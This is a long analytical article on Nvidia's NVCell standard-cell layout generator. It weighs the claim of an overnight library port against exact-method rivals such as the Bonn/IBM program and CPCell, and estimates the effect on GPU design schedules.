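Besides Sticks, NVCell's own checker, Nvidia uses IC Validator, a commercial checker from the chip-software maker Synopsys. Kanagaratnam (2026), in *Taming Advanced Node Physical Verification*, describes how Nvidia runs it on everything from single cells to complete chips. The article is on Synopsys's own blog, so its praise for the product means little, but it is good evidence that Nvidia checks its standard cells with IC Validator. If "clean" in the NVCell papers means only that Sticks found no errors, IC Validator could still find some.

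The rule sets are growing quickly, and some rules now depend on a wire's voltage as well as its shape. According to Kanagaratnam, preparing the rules took longer than checking the layout in many runs, until Synopsys made the preparation about 20 times faster. Preparation time matters for standard cells because they are so small. If preparation took one minute and engineers checked 2,750 cells separately, it would add about 46 hours. They can avoid most of that by putting many cells into one test layout.

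Characterization could take longer than the layout run. Zhang and colleagues spent more than five days simulating 19,500 layouts for their FusionCell study, or at least 22 seconds per layout. At that speed, 2,750 cells would take 17 hours for one set of conditions, and ten combinations of temperature, voltage and transistor speed would take a week. The comparison is rough because their cells were for a simplified 7nm process. Characterization can be split efficiently across many machines, and engineers probably spend most of their time on it setting up the runs and investigating odd results.

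Engineers also have to finish any cells that the program couldn't. The effort depends heavily on the success rate. If a leftover cell takes only the average five hours, the totals for a library of 2,750 cells are:

| Share finished by the program | Cells left | Work by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92% (2021) | 220 | 6.4 person-months |
| 98.9% (NVCell 2) | 30 | 0.9 person-months |
| 100% (2024 version) | 0 | None |

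The leftover cells are the hard ones, so they would take longer than average. If they took three times as long, the first row would rise to 19 person-months, nearly a quarter of the old total. Going from 92% to 100% may therefore have saved engineers more work than any gain in speed.

### What did the ten months include?

Dally's comparison is fair only if NVCell does the same job the eight people did. PC Gamer quotes him as saying they used to "port" the library, which could mean everything from sizing the transistors to characterization, not just the layout.

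If the "few months" of manual work in the 2023 slides by Ho and colleagues were the layout work at Nvidia, and took four of Dally's ten months, then six months of work remain and the whole port is about 1.7 times as fast. If all ten months were layout, the program replaced nearly all of that work, but sizing and characterization took additional time and still do.

The tasks can also overlap. A team can start characterizing simple gates while colleagues are still drawing flip-flops, so the "ten months" may cover several kinds of work done in parallel, from the first cell to the last. The eighty person-months would then include some characterization, even if layout determined the schedule.

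Dally attributed the overnight result to NVCell by name, though Nvidia may have automated other steps with other programs, and he may have been thinking of the whole system.

### Cells that span several rows

All the success rates in Nvidia's papers are for cells one row high or for tests that don't specify the height. In 2021, the obstacle was that Sticks couldn't handle taller cells. In 2023, Ho and colleagues listed taller cells as future work. The slides for their 2024 version call the 1,078 cells at 5nm an "entire cell library", but the paper specifies that they are only the single-row cells.

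Leaving out cells that take up more than one row could matter a great deal, since they make up almost half of one industrial 7nm library. Designers use several rows when a circuit would be too wide for one, or when one row doesn't have enough tracks to wire it. The number of tracks per row has been falling from node to node.

Twenty pairs of transistors have 20! possible orders whether they are in one row or two rows of ten, so a two-row cell isn't necessarily harder to search. But the placer has to measure different things. The cell's width is that of the longer row, so the program has to balance the two. Each row has its own horizontal tracks, so a single count of the wires over each column no longer shows whether they fit. Some connections also have to cross the power rail between the rows, and the checker has to test the shapes on both sides of the rail together.

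Nvidia hasn't published a version of NVCell that does this. The 2024 slides no longer list multi-row cells as future work, which could mean that Nvidia had solved the problem or had other priorities. Nvidia's list of Chia-Tung Ho's publications includes only one later paper on standard cell layout, the one on the GPT-3.5 experiment, and that paper doesn't mention multi-row cells.

Dally's library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells is also much bigger than the ones in the papers. The 5nm tests covered 1,078 cells, and the two 3nm libraries have 1,396 between them. The extra cells may be multi-row cells, cells for other row heights, or newer additions. If a third of the library spanned several rows and engineers still drew those cells by hand in the average time, they would need about 27 person-months, and "overnight" would apply only to the rest of the library.

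Very large cells are another gap. Ho and colleagues designed the 2024 version for cells with hundreds of transistors, but the largest of the 94 hard cells in their set has 114.

### Whom was Nvidia still hiring?

Nvidia was looking for library engineers a few months before Dally's remark. Its advertisement for a *Senior Library Design Engineer* (2025), which the job site Simplify copied in November 2025, lists eight duties, none of which is drawing cells. Most concern characterization and the models behind it. The engineer would also compare cell architectures, check how transistors age and heat up, and compare simulations with measurements on real silicon.

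That is what one would expect if a program draws them, but it's weak evidence. Nvidia may have separate layout specialists, and it required applicants for this job to have a strong background in standard cell layout. It could want that experience for repairing difficult cells, or just for judging the program's output.

A month earlier, Nvidia advertised for a new graduate to join its standard cell library team. *CAD Engineer, Physical Design* (2025) lists the main duties as developing cell templates for new processes, improving how the team validates and releases libraries, and writing scripts. Templates are prepared before a run, and validation and release come after it.

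Both texts are copies posted on job boards, and neither gives the size of the team. They show that Nvidia still wanted people for the work around the layouts in late 2025, but not whether it needed fewer than before.

### The years it took to build the program

The overnight figure also leaves out the work of developing NVCell. The published versions span 39 months, from December 2020 to March 2024. The main papers have three, eight and seven authors, who presumably had other work. If the project needed the equivalent of three full-time people over that period, it took 117 person-months, about as much work as one and a half manual ports. The real figure could easily be twice that, since work began before the first paper and probably continued after the last.

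Even so, Nvidia would recover the effort after two or three libraries, and it may need more than one library per node. The financial saving per port is modest for a company of its size. The senior library job paid $136,000 to $212,800 a year, so 80 person-months cost $0.9 million to $1.4 million in salaries. Those 80 person-months are also about 0.2% of the 3,000 person-years that Dally said it takes to design a new GPU, according to the transcript of his Singapore talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

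## Do other automatic methods do as well without reinforcement learning?

At least one other program can produce a whole library overnight without reinforcement learning. Hougardy and colleagues, from the University of Bonn and IBM, used theirs to lay out 261 cells for a 2nm process in 15 hours. The logic cells and latches went into industrial use without manual changes. For many cells, the program can prove that no narrower layout exists, which NVCell can't do. But its library was about a tenth the size of the one Dally described, and no published test compares the two programs on the same cells.

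### How an exact method works

The Bonn program and most of its academic rivals use exact methods. They translate the netlist and the design rules into a list of conditions and pass the list to a solver, a general-purpose program that looks for values meeting all of them. Any values it finds describe a legal layout. If there are none, the solver can prove that too, given enough time. The main techniques are:

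- SAT (Boolean satisfiability) sets true-or-false variables so that a list of logical conditions holds.
- SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) also allows conditions on numbers, such as x − y ≥ 10.
- Integer programming looks for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities and make some sum, such as the total wire length, as small as possible.
- Branch-and-bound divides the possibilities into branches and skips every branch that can't contain a better solution than the best one so far.

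A spacing rule shows what the translation involves. Suppose two facing wire ends on one track must have at least two free grid points between them. Let R3 be true if a wire has its right end at point 3, and let L4 and L5 be true if another wire has its left end at point 4 or 5. If a wire ends at point 3, the next one can start at point 6 at the earliest, so there are two conditions:

```
For a SAT solver:        For integer programming:
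not (R3 and L4)          R3 + L4 ≤ 1
not (R3 and L5)          R3 + L5 ≤ 1
```

In the right-hand column, 1 means true and 0 means false. A track with eight points needs 13 conditions like these for this one rule. Kahng, Kang and colleagues encode their spacing rules this way in *Au-MEDAL*.

Hougardy and colleagues don't use a fixed grid. Their building blocks are pieces of wire whose ends can move, so the positions of the ends are variables too. If pieces 1 and 2 are both in the layout, the distance between their ends, x2 − x1, must be at least λ. An integer program can express the "if" with a large constant M:

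x2 − x1 ≥ λ − M × (2 − a1 − a2)

Here a1 is 1 if the layout uses piece 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and a2 is the same for piece 2. If λ = 10 and M = 1,000, the right side is 10 when the layout uses both pieces, so the rule applies. When it uses only one, the right side is −990, which any pair of positions in a small cell satisfies, so the rule has no effect.

The program finds the narrowest layout by trying different widths. If there is a legal layout with nine columns and the solver proves that there is none with eight, nine is the minimum. But the proof depends on the encoding. If a programmer makes one rule too strict, the solver may rule out a legal layout.

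The other weakness is time. *Standard Cell Layout Generation* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout problem as NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

### The program from Bonn and IBM

Hougardy, Klotz and colleagues (2026) released the test data for the 2026 paper on this program on 30 July, in *Schematics and Layouts for NS3K-Based Cells*. They described the paper as one for ICCAD, a design automation conference held in San Jose from 8 to 12 November (ICCAD, 2026). The program builds on BonnCell, which Hougardy and three others published in 2020 for 7nm cells.

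The program places transistors by branch-and-bound, building up a placement bit by bit and abandoning it as soon as it can't lead to a legal cell of the required width. For example, if the remaining transistors need at least three diffusion breaks and there is only room for two, the program skips every way of completing that placement.

This also works for cells that span several rows, which none of NVCell's published versions can lay out. The program treats a two-row cell as one long row with a cut in the middle. Two regions with different connections can meet at the cut, because they end up in different rows and never touch. Each cut can save one break at most, so

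breaks in n rows ≥ max(0, breaks in one row − (n − 1))

If a set of transistors needs five breaks in one row, it needs at least four in two rows and at least two in four rows.

The Bonn program also uses a SAT solver to check whether the wires fit, whereas NVCell's placer predicts this. The solver applies a limited set of rules to partial placements and all the rules to complete ones. A single cell can require more than 100 million checks, over 10 million of them with the full rules. At one second each, the full checks alone would take almost four months.

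Two changes make this practical. The first is to run the checks with a SAT solver instead of integer programming, which BonnCell used. SAT is much faster because the placer only needs a check that a legal wiring exists, not the best wiring. The second is to reuse results between checks. If one check shows that two wires always block each other in a certain arrangement, the next can use that fact instead of deriving it again.

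A SAT solver's wiring is legal but usually far too long. For the final layout, a path search therefore finds short wires, and the solver selects which to undo when they conflict. An integer program then shortens the wiring further, one small part of the cell at a time.

### What it achieved on public cells

Hougardy and colleagues tested the program on NS3K, the public model of a 3nm process, which comes with its own cell library. These are some of the average widths, in gate columns:

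| Cells | Number | NS3K library | Bonn program | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND and OR gates | 7 | 7.43 | 6.43 | 20 seconds |
| Inverters and buffers | 15 | 13.67 | 13.67 | 3 minutes |
| Flip-flops | 2 | 10.50 | 9.00 | 5 minutes |
| Flip-flops with a test input | 2 | 15.00 | 12.00 | 88 minutes |
| Full adder | 1 | 11.00 | 8.00 | 5 minutes |
| All cells | 52 | 8.96 | 8.31 | |

The average reduction is 7%, and the program proved that all 52 layouts are as narrow as the rules allow. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1% or so that NVCell probably saves, because the baselines differ. NVCell's baseline was a commercial library, whose designers had a strong reason to save every column. The NS3K library is a research project, and its designers may have left more room for improvement.

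Another comparison suggests that exact placement gains little on small cells. *Nanosheet FET standard cell library synthesis with pin access optimization* (Shih, Lin and Li, 2026) uses a solver only for the wiring. Its placement method pairs transistors with the same gate signal, joins the pairs into chains and then tries different orders of the chains. This doesn't guarantee the narrowest layout. Yet on the 38 cells that both groups laid out with the same number of rows, its layouts total 322 columns, less than 1% more than the 319 columns of the provably narrowest layouts. Many of the NVCell layouts that tied with human designs may be optimal too, though nobody has proved it.

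Larger cells are harder to lay out. Under stricter rules that Hougardy and colleagues wrote to resemble a real 2nm process, the program laid out a 28-transistor flip-flop in 60 seconds and proved that its nine columns were the minimum. For a storage cell with 60 transistors, the best layout it found had 23 columns. It could only prove that at least 19 were necessary, so a narrower layout may exist. Without using M2, a layer needed for the wires between cells, the same cell took 31 columns.

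For most latches and flip-flops, Hougardy and colleagues gave up the guarantee to save time. One of their methods divides the circuit into parts and places them one after another. Another places small groups of transistors as fixed blocks. A local search then moves a few transistors at a time to make the cell narrower.

### The Samsung library

The 15-hour run used Samsung's 2nm process, SF2. The library has 195 logic cells, 47 latches and 19 local clock buffers, which pass the clock signal on to nearby storage cells. The largest cell has 160 transistors. Every layout passed DRC and LVS.

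Hougardy and colleagues report that the 242 logic cells and latches went straight into industrial use, and that the layout flow is part of the production of a high-end 2nm processor, which they don't name. Nvidia has made no statement this clear about NVCell's use in real products.

The clock buffers needed more work because they can have more than 200 transistors in four or six rows, too many for an exact search. The program first arranges blocks of transistors as rectangles and plans the main wires between them. It then fills in one small section after another, from left to right in each row. Hougardy and colleagues rate the results as comparable to several weeks of work by experienced designers, but engineers still have to adjust the transistor sizes to meet the timing targets. After each adjustment, the program redraws the buffer in a special mode that changes its parasitics as little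 as possible.

The paper doesn't describe the computers used for the 15-hour Samsung run. That run must have handled many cells at once, because in the public tests a single clock buffer with 141 transistors took 11 hours on 16 processor threads. At the Samsung run's rate, a library of 2,750 cells would take about a week, compared with one night for NVCell. But many of Nvidia's cells presumably differ only in drive strength, and the Bonn group may have used more or less hardware than Nvidia.

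Hougardy and colleagues also don't publish a comparison with hand-drawn widths for the Samsung library. They only say that the results are similar to those for the public cells.

### Generators from universities

CPCell, a program by Cheng and colleagues in San Diego, places and wires a cell in one step. Its solver combines SAT with integer programming. It keeps track of the best layout found so far and a lower bound, a value that no layout can beat. If the layout's value equals that bound, the layout is optimal.

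In one run on a 24-transistor flip-flop, the solver found its final layout after 11 minutes, then spent more than three and a half hours proving that no better one existed. Cheng and colleagues have since cut the time for this cell to under two minutes, partly by grouping transistors. For large cells, they let the solver stop when the layout is within 0.5% or 1% of the lower bound, in which case they guarantee only the width, not the wire length.

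They also ran four programs on three flip-flops, using the same computer:

| Program | 24 transistors | 28 transistors | 44 transistors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROBE3.0 | 18 columns, 4.7 hours | 20 columns, 1.3 hours | No layout |
| SMTCell-GR | 18 columns, 2.5 hours | No layout | No layout |
| SO3-Cell | 14 columns, 4.4 minutes | 17 columns, out of time | No layout |
| CPCell | 14 columns, 1.8 minutes | 17 columns, 1.8 hours | 25 columns, 4.4 hours |

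The time limit was about 42 hours. The table shows how much these programs have improved, but the comparison isn't independent, because the developers of all four overlap. The programs also don't support exactly the same rules.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues presented *SO3-Cell* at ICCAD in October 2025. For the comparison above, they restricted its search for equivalent netlists to save time, but it still reached the limit on two of the three cells.

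CPCell's run times also rise steeply. Without grouping, the 24-transistor flip-flop took four minutes, and a stronger version with 34 transistors took 37 hours. The largest cell in the study, a 48-transistor buffer, took only nine minutes with early stopping because it has five connections, compared with 29 in the 44-transistor flip-flop. NVCell's test cells had up to 114 transistors, so CPCell could not yet replace NVCell for a full industrial library.

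Au-MEDAL avoids much of this difficulty by doing only the routing. Kahng and colleagues took finished placements for ASAP7, the model 7nm process, from three sources and rerouted every cell with an SMT solver. About 94% of the cells took less than five minutes each, and none took more than three hours. Every cell passed the design rule check.

Two of the sources were other automatic programs, Csyn-fp and NCTUcell. With their own wiring, only 92 of 169 Csyn-fp cells and 70 of 75 NCTUcell cells were clean. Au-MEDAL rewired all of them cleanly without moving a transistor, so the problem was the original wiring, not the placements.

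The third source was the hand-designed ASAP7 library, so this is one of the few public comparisons between a program and human designers. On the 172 hand-made placements, Au-MEDAL's wiring reduced power by about 2% for rising signals and 1% for falling ones, and delay by 0.1%. These are averages over all the cells, and Nvidia has not published such averages for NVCell. Better wiring alone therefore seems to have little effect on speed. Kahng and colleagues likewise say that most of a cell's electrical behaviour depends on the circuit and the placement.

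The number of cells that used M2 fell from 20 to 4. But human designers were still slightly better at making cells easy to connect. In one of three complete circuits built from the cells, the chip-level wiring had 418 rule violations with Au-MEDAL's cells and 312 with the hand-wired ones. The other two circuits had nearly equal numbers.

Shih and colleagues got a better result at this level with their NS3K cells. A circuit built from these cells had 3.2% less area, 16.5% less wire and 97.6% fewer rule violations than one built from the hand-made library. They had designed the cells with several ways to reach each pin.

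### A learning method for moving cells between nodes

*Automatic Generation Strategy for Standard Cell Layout in DTCO Process*, the 2025 study that moved a flip-flop from 55nm to 28nm, does use reinforcement learning, but for placement and not for fixing the wires. The method is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After every action it corrects the estimate:

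new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

α controls the size of the correction, and γ controls how much future rewards count. Suppose the old estimate for swapping a transistor's source and drain is 2. The swap earns a reward of 1 because it lets two transistors share diffusion, and the best estimate for the next action is 3. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2) = 2.17. The reward also depends on congestion and density. A conventional shortest-path search then draws the wires.

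The researchers report clean 55nm cells with the same area as hand-drawn ones and lower delay and power. They also write that the 2021 version of NVCell couldn't meet the requirements of migration between processes, but Nvidia has since used NVCell at several nodes. The migration study shows only one flip-flop at the new node, which is weak evidence that Q-learning would work on a modern library.

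### Can a company buy a program like this?

Commercial programs for creating cell layouts include Cello, which Silvaco, an American chip-software company, markets for both creating and migrating standard cell libraries. Some of the researchers on the migration study work for Primarius, a Chinese software vendor, so that method may also end up in a product.

It is hard to tell how good such products are at the newest nodes. Cheng and colleagues compared the features of eight layout programs, including NVCell but no commercial products. The academic groups use commercial software mostly for steps other than layout. Hougardy and colleagues check their cells with a tool from Synopsys, and Kahng and colleagues use one from Siemens. Cheng and colleagues extract parasitics and characterize their cells with Cadence's software.

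Nvidia and IBM both worked for years on their own programs, which suggests that they couldn't buy what they needed. They may also have wanted a program that their engineers could change quickly, or wanted to keep their methods private.

### The argument over encoding the rules

Ren and colleagues objected to exact methods in 2021, arguing that it is difficult to encode every rule for a new node and that SAT routers often fail on complicated cells. They cited BonnCell as an example of the first problem but acknowledged that such programs could wire very complex 7nm cells.

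The objection about encoding was reasonable at the time, because adapting the Bonn program to an industrial process used to take months. It now takes a few weeks, and the simpler NS3K rules took a few hours. Hougardy and colleagues attribute the improvement to splitting each rule into two functions. One finds the pieces of metal that could break the rule together, and the other adds the condition they must satisfy. Factory manuals define rules in much the same terms, such as the distance from a corner to a wire end. These terms change little between nodes, so programmers can reuse most of the functions. The method works because most rules involve only a few neighbouring pieces of metal, and NVCell's repair agent also depends on this.

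NVCell's rule checker also has to be programmed for a new node, and language models may soon make any difference in effort between the methods unimportant. Nvidia's DRC-Coder writes code for the checker, and AutoDRI, built by Chen and colleagues, writes the equivalent conditions for a solver. In AutoDRI, one agent translates the written rules into conditions, and others test them and send corrections. On 41 cells with more than ten complex rules, nearly all the layouts passed the checks, and the solver was about as fast as with conditions written by hand.

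The objection to SAT applied to routers that list possible paths for each connection and then use SAT to choose a combination without conflicts. Such a router fails if the right path isn't on the list. Hougardy and colleagues let the solver choose from every wiring that the rules allow. Ren and colleagues were right that exact methods have trouble with large cells, as CPCell's running times show. But the Bonn program can still lay out large cells if it doesn't have to guarantee an optimal result, and NVCell doesn't guarantee one either.

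Hougardy and colleagues write that Nvidia's first router may fail on some cells and that NVCell 2 can produce suboptimal layouts. Nvidia's figures support both points, but the criticism doesn't cover the 2024 version, which finished the whole 5nm library and produced fewer cells that were wider than the hand-drawn ones.

### Why nobody can rank them fairly

The published tests differ in almost every respect:

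| Program | Process | Largest cell | Time | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVCell, 2024 version | Industrial 5nm and 3nm | 114 transistors | No total published | Results only for single-row cells at 5nm |
| Bonn program | Samsung 2nm, NS3K | 160 transistors | 15 hours for 261 cells | No proof for large cells |
| CPCell | PROBE3.0, a research process | 48 transistors | Seconds to 19 hours per cell | Slow on large flip-flops |
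| Au-MEDAL | ASAP7 | Not stated | Up to 3 hours per cell | Routing only |

A program that makes 98% of its cells as narrow as hand-drawn ones may have been compared with the work of better designers, or held to tighter rules, than one that beats hand-drawn cells by 7%. The programs also ran on different computers and were built with different aims. Nvidia counts clean cells and columns, while Kahng and colleagues put more weight on pins that are easy to reach.

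Nvidia's library and program are both private, so only Nvidia could arrange a direct comparison. Hougardy, Klotz and colleagues (2026) have published suitable test cells, with the netlists, the number of rows for each cell, their stricter version of the NS3K rules, and their finished layouts. Of the 297 layouts, 240 are one row high, and NVCell should be able to attempt those cells. The minimum width is known for many of the cells, so a test on them would show how far NVCell's layouts are from the optimum, not just whether they match a human designer's.

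To use the stricter rules, other groups would have to obtain one particular version of the NS3K files, because the rules come as a list of changes to that version. The licence also excludes commercial use, which might deter companies. Even a complete test would not match the conditions either program was designed for, because the rules are still simpler than a real factory's and every transistor has the same sheet width and switching voltage.

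## How much faster does this make the design of a whole chip?

NVCell probably doesn't make designing a completely new chip much faster, but it perhaps saves several months when a company moves an existing design to a new process. The saving depends on whether anyone was waiting for the cell library. Nvidia has never published how much sooner it finished a GPU because of NVCell. Dally says a different stage, verification, takes the longest.

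### When does a faster port shorten the project?

Many tasks in a chip project run in parallel, but some can't start until others are finished. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines how long the project takes. Shortening a task on this path makes the project finish earlier, until another chain becomes the longest, while shortening any other task only adds spare time to the schedule.

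Here is an invented schedule for a new chip:

| Task | Months | Has to wait for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan the architecture and describe the logic | 16 | Nothing |
| Verify the logic | 14 | The description |
| Port the cell library | 10 | The factory's rules |
| Place and wire the cells across the chip | 8 | The description and the library |
| Final checks | 2 | Verification and wiring |

The project ends with tape-out, when the company sends the finished geometry to the factory. If the factory's rules are ready at the start, an overnight port does not make tape-out any earlier, because even without it the library is finished in month 10, six months before anyone needs it. Engineers wire the chip by month 24, verification lasts until month 30, and tape-out is in month 32.

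If the rules aren't ready until month 16, a ten-month port lasts until month 26 and the wiring until month 34, so tape-out slips to month 36. With an overnight port, the wiring is done in month 24, but the engineers still have to wait for verification, so tape-out is in month 32. Cutting ten months from the port saves only four months overall.

The port matters most when a company only wants to make an existing chip design in a new process. If rechecking the old logic takes four months, it doesn't delay the project. The port, the wiring and the final checks happen one after another, so an overnight port cuts the project from 20 months to 10.

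The overnight run probably covers only the layout, so the other work on the library may still take months. The middle column below assumes that it takes six:

| Month of tape-out | Ten-month port | Six-month port | Overnight port |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New chip, rules ready at the start | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| New chip, rules ready in month 16 | 36 | 32 | 32 |
| Existing design, new process | 20 | 16 | 10 |

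In real projects, engineers can start wiring with a preliminary library, which makes a late port less harmful than the table suggests. But factories also tend to revise the rules of a new process before settling them. If a revision affects a third of the cells, redrawing those by hand at the old rate takes more than three months, possibly when the schedule has no slack left.

Dally didn't say whether the port used to delay Nvidia's chips. The team's size, eight people, is a small hint that it usually didn't. Cells don't depend on each other, so 16 people could have finished in roughly half the time, and Nvidia could easily have afforded eight more if the port had been delaying a GPU.

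### Verification takes longer

Verification means checking that the logic does what the designers intended. In the conversation at GTC, Dally said Nvidia wants to shorten the stretch before tape-out, and that "the real long pole" there is design verification, as PC Gamer quotes him. (The long pole is the task that takes the longest and holds up the rest.)

Verification takes so long because engineers can't test every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years, and an adder is a tiny part of a GPU. Engineers therefore simulate selected cases and use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every input. Dally hopes AI can produce such proofs faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia also still has to emulate its designs, running them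 on special hardware before the chip exists.

NVCell can't help much here, because most of this work involves examining the description of the logic, which is the same no matter which cells the chip later uses.

Nvidia's most relevant announcement since then came at the Design Automation Conference in July 2026. In a blog post, Nvidia writes that engineers spend years validating a chip through thousands of iterations, and that its new Vera CPU runs two of the main verification programs up to 1.5 times as fast. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) explains that GPUs have helped logic simulation and formal verification less than other parts of chip design, because both need fast individual cores and efficient memory.

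Making these programs 1.5 times faster can bring tape-out forward by more than cutting the port from ten months to a night. If half of the 14 months of verification in the invented schedule is spent waiting for them, those seven months shrink to 4.7. Tape-out then comes 2.3 months earlier, even in the case where the overnight port saved nothing.

That calculation is optimistic because "up to" describes the best cases. ChannelLife notes that Nvidia described the results as early and did not disclose the full range of workloads it tested. The baseline was a system with AMD's Epyc processors (Burt, 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*). Burt quotes Tim Costa, who runs Nvidia's computational engineering business, as saying the opportunity is "to accelerate the full engineering loop, not isolated tools". Nvidia did not give a figure for how much shorter that loop has become.

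### A whole chip from a prompt

Dally would like to tell a program "Design me a new GPU" and have the design finished a couple of days later without his involvement. According to Computer Weekly, he admitted that this is a long way off. He expects such a system to have a master agent that directs specialized agents, which would negotiate over the architecture much as engineers do in meetings. Nvidia's present tools do narrower jobs, such as designing arithmetic circuits (PrefixRL) and answering engineers' questions (ChipNeMo).

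Other companies have made quick progress since March 2026. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* mentions a startup whose agents turned a 219-word specification into a simple processor, roughly equal to a cheap Intel chip from 2011. The startup tested it in simulation but did not manufacture it. In August, Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. In November, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) described Frostbite, a processor that had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. On the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, the figure was 3.83 times.

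These projects show that AI can shorten verification, at least for designs much smaller than a GPU. They also skip the stage where NVCell is used. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a ready-made chip that engineers can reconfigure, so it needed no new standard cells.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a closer comparison because it is a large commercial product. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom in nine months, using its own models, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. According to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, the usual time is 18 to 24 months, and AI is now bringing it below a year.

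A ten-month port would have taken longer than the entire Jalapeño project. OpenAI and Broadcom presumably used an existing library, as most chip designers can. But if AI shortens the other stages this much, the port will more often hold up the chip at companies that draw their own cells by hand. NVCell may therefore save more time on future chips than it did on past ones.

It is hard to judge how soon that will happen for GPUs. Parekh also reports on a chip-design benchmark that Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released in October 2026. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%.

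### Trying out a process before it is fixed

A fast port also lets engineers do things they would otherwise not attempt. Ho and colleagues list four benefits of automatic layout on their slides: faster turnaround, exploring more designs, adding more custom cells, and design-technology co-optimization (DTCO).

DTCO means developing a manufacturing process and the circuits for it together. For example, engineers might consider moving the metal lines closer together, which makes room for more wires but may require stricter rules that make some cells wider. To find out whether chips would get smaller, they need a set of cells drawn under the new rules and a trial circuit built from them.

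This feedback usually takes weeks or months, according to Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2021), in *PROBE2.0*. A full library takes too much work, so engineers typically draw only 15 to 60 important cells by hand for each set of options. *PROBE2.0* describes a program that generates the cells with a solver instead and can assess hundreds of options within days. These are the choices it supports:

| Choice | Options |
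| --- | --- |
| Fins per transistor | 2 or 3 |
| Gate pitch | 48 or 54 nanometres |
| Metal pitch | 24, 32 or 40 nanometres |
| Routing tracks | 4, 5 or 6 |
| Power connections | 3 types |
| Minimum access points per pin | 2 or 3 |
| Design rules | Loose or tight |

A cell's height depends on its number of tracks and the location of its power rails. A cell with four tracks is six tracks high if the rails are on M1, but only five if they are buried in the silicon.

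There are 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations, though some may not be sensible. Drawing 30 cells for every combination would take one person 32 years at the old average of about five hours a cell. The tool would take 58 hours at the 16 seconds a cell that Dally's overnight figure implies. Neither figure includes the work of changing the rule checker for each set of rules.

Cheng and colleagues then measure how much wiring each option can take. They start with a circuit that is easy to wire and swap random pairs of neighbouring cells, which tangles the connections a little more each time. When the wiring program can no longer finish without too many rule violations, they divide the number of swaps by the number of cells. For example, an option scores 6 if a circuit of 10,000 cells fails after 60,000 swaps. An option whose circuit fails after 45,000 swaps scores 4.5 and will probably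 need more empty space between its cells.

Engineers can't get this information from the cells alone, as the San Diego group's image encoder showed. Placing vertical tracks closer together cut the encoder's area by about a fifth at the highest target speed, far more than the roughly 1% that NVCell's cells probably save over hand-drawn ones.

Nvidia has not published an example of a process or library it improved this way. It doesn't own a factory, so it can only choose among the options a manufacturer allows or try to persuade the manufacturer to change them. NVCell's two 3nm libraries, which have different numbers of routing tracks, are at least consistent with such use.

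Custom cells are a simpler benefit. If a GPU's arithmetic units contain the same three cells side by side 100 million times, a designer could combine the three into one cell. Suppose this saves three gate columns, each 50 nanometres wide and 200 nanometres high. The area saved is 0.03 square micrometres per use, or 3 square millimetres across the chip. Someone drawing cells by hand might not have time to try this for dozens of combinations, most of which would be useless. With NVCell, a designer could request a cell mid-project and soon know how wide it is, although somebody would still have to characterize it.

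### Do AI chips now help to design their successors?

*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* argues that Nvidia's GPUs train the AI that designs its next GPUs, so each generation speeds up the next. The GPUs do help design their successors, but NVCell contributes very little to this loop. For the gains to compound, a better GPU has to improve the design tools, and the improved tools have to produce a GPU that is noticeably better or earlier.

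Both links are weak for NVCell. The repair agent trained on a single old GPU, and the published versions ran mainly on ordinary processors. Even if the current version runs entirely on a GPU, doubling the GPU's speed would only shorten the run from a night to half a night. In the other direction, 1% less area for the cells might leave room for 1% more arithmetic units, which would hardly change how fast anyone can train a model.

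Vera is a better example of using chips to design chips. Nvidia is using it to design Rosa, the CPU it plans to launch in 2028, and calls this a "continuous feedback loop". But Vera mostly speeds up conventional verification software, so this loop would exist without AI.

Language models that write and check the logic could have a larger effect because those tasks take longer. Parekh reports that Anthropic's 15-person chip team has found Claude shortens its design work. But the team compared its own progress with estimates of how long Nvidia and AMD would take, and Anthropic presented the result to potential investors.

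Nvidia's release dates don't settle the question either. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of an "annual cadence" of new AI supercomputers, IT-Online reported. But a company can release a new generation every year even if each one takes nearly three years, as long as it works on three at once. The chips are also getting more complicated, so productivity could rise a lot even if design time stayed the same. Costa told journalists that single packages are approaching a trillion transistors.

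Measuring the effect would require knowing how many months and person-years several successive GPUs took to design, and adjusting for their complexity. Dally has given one such figure, 3,000 person-years for a new GPU, but none for an earlier GPU.
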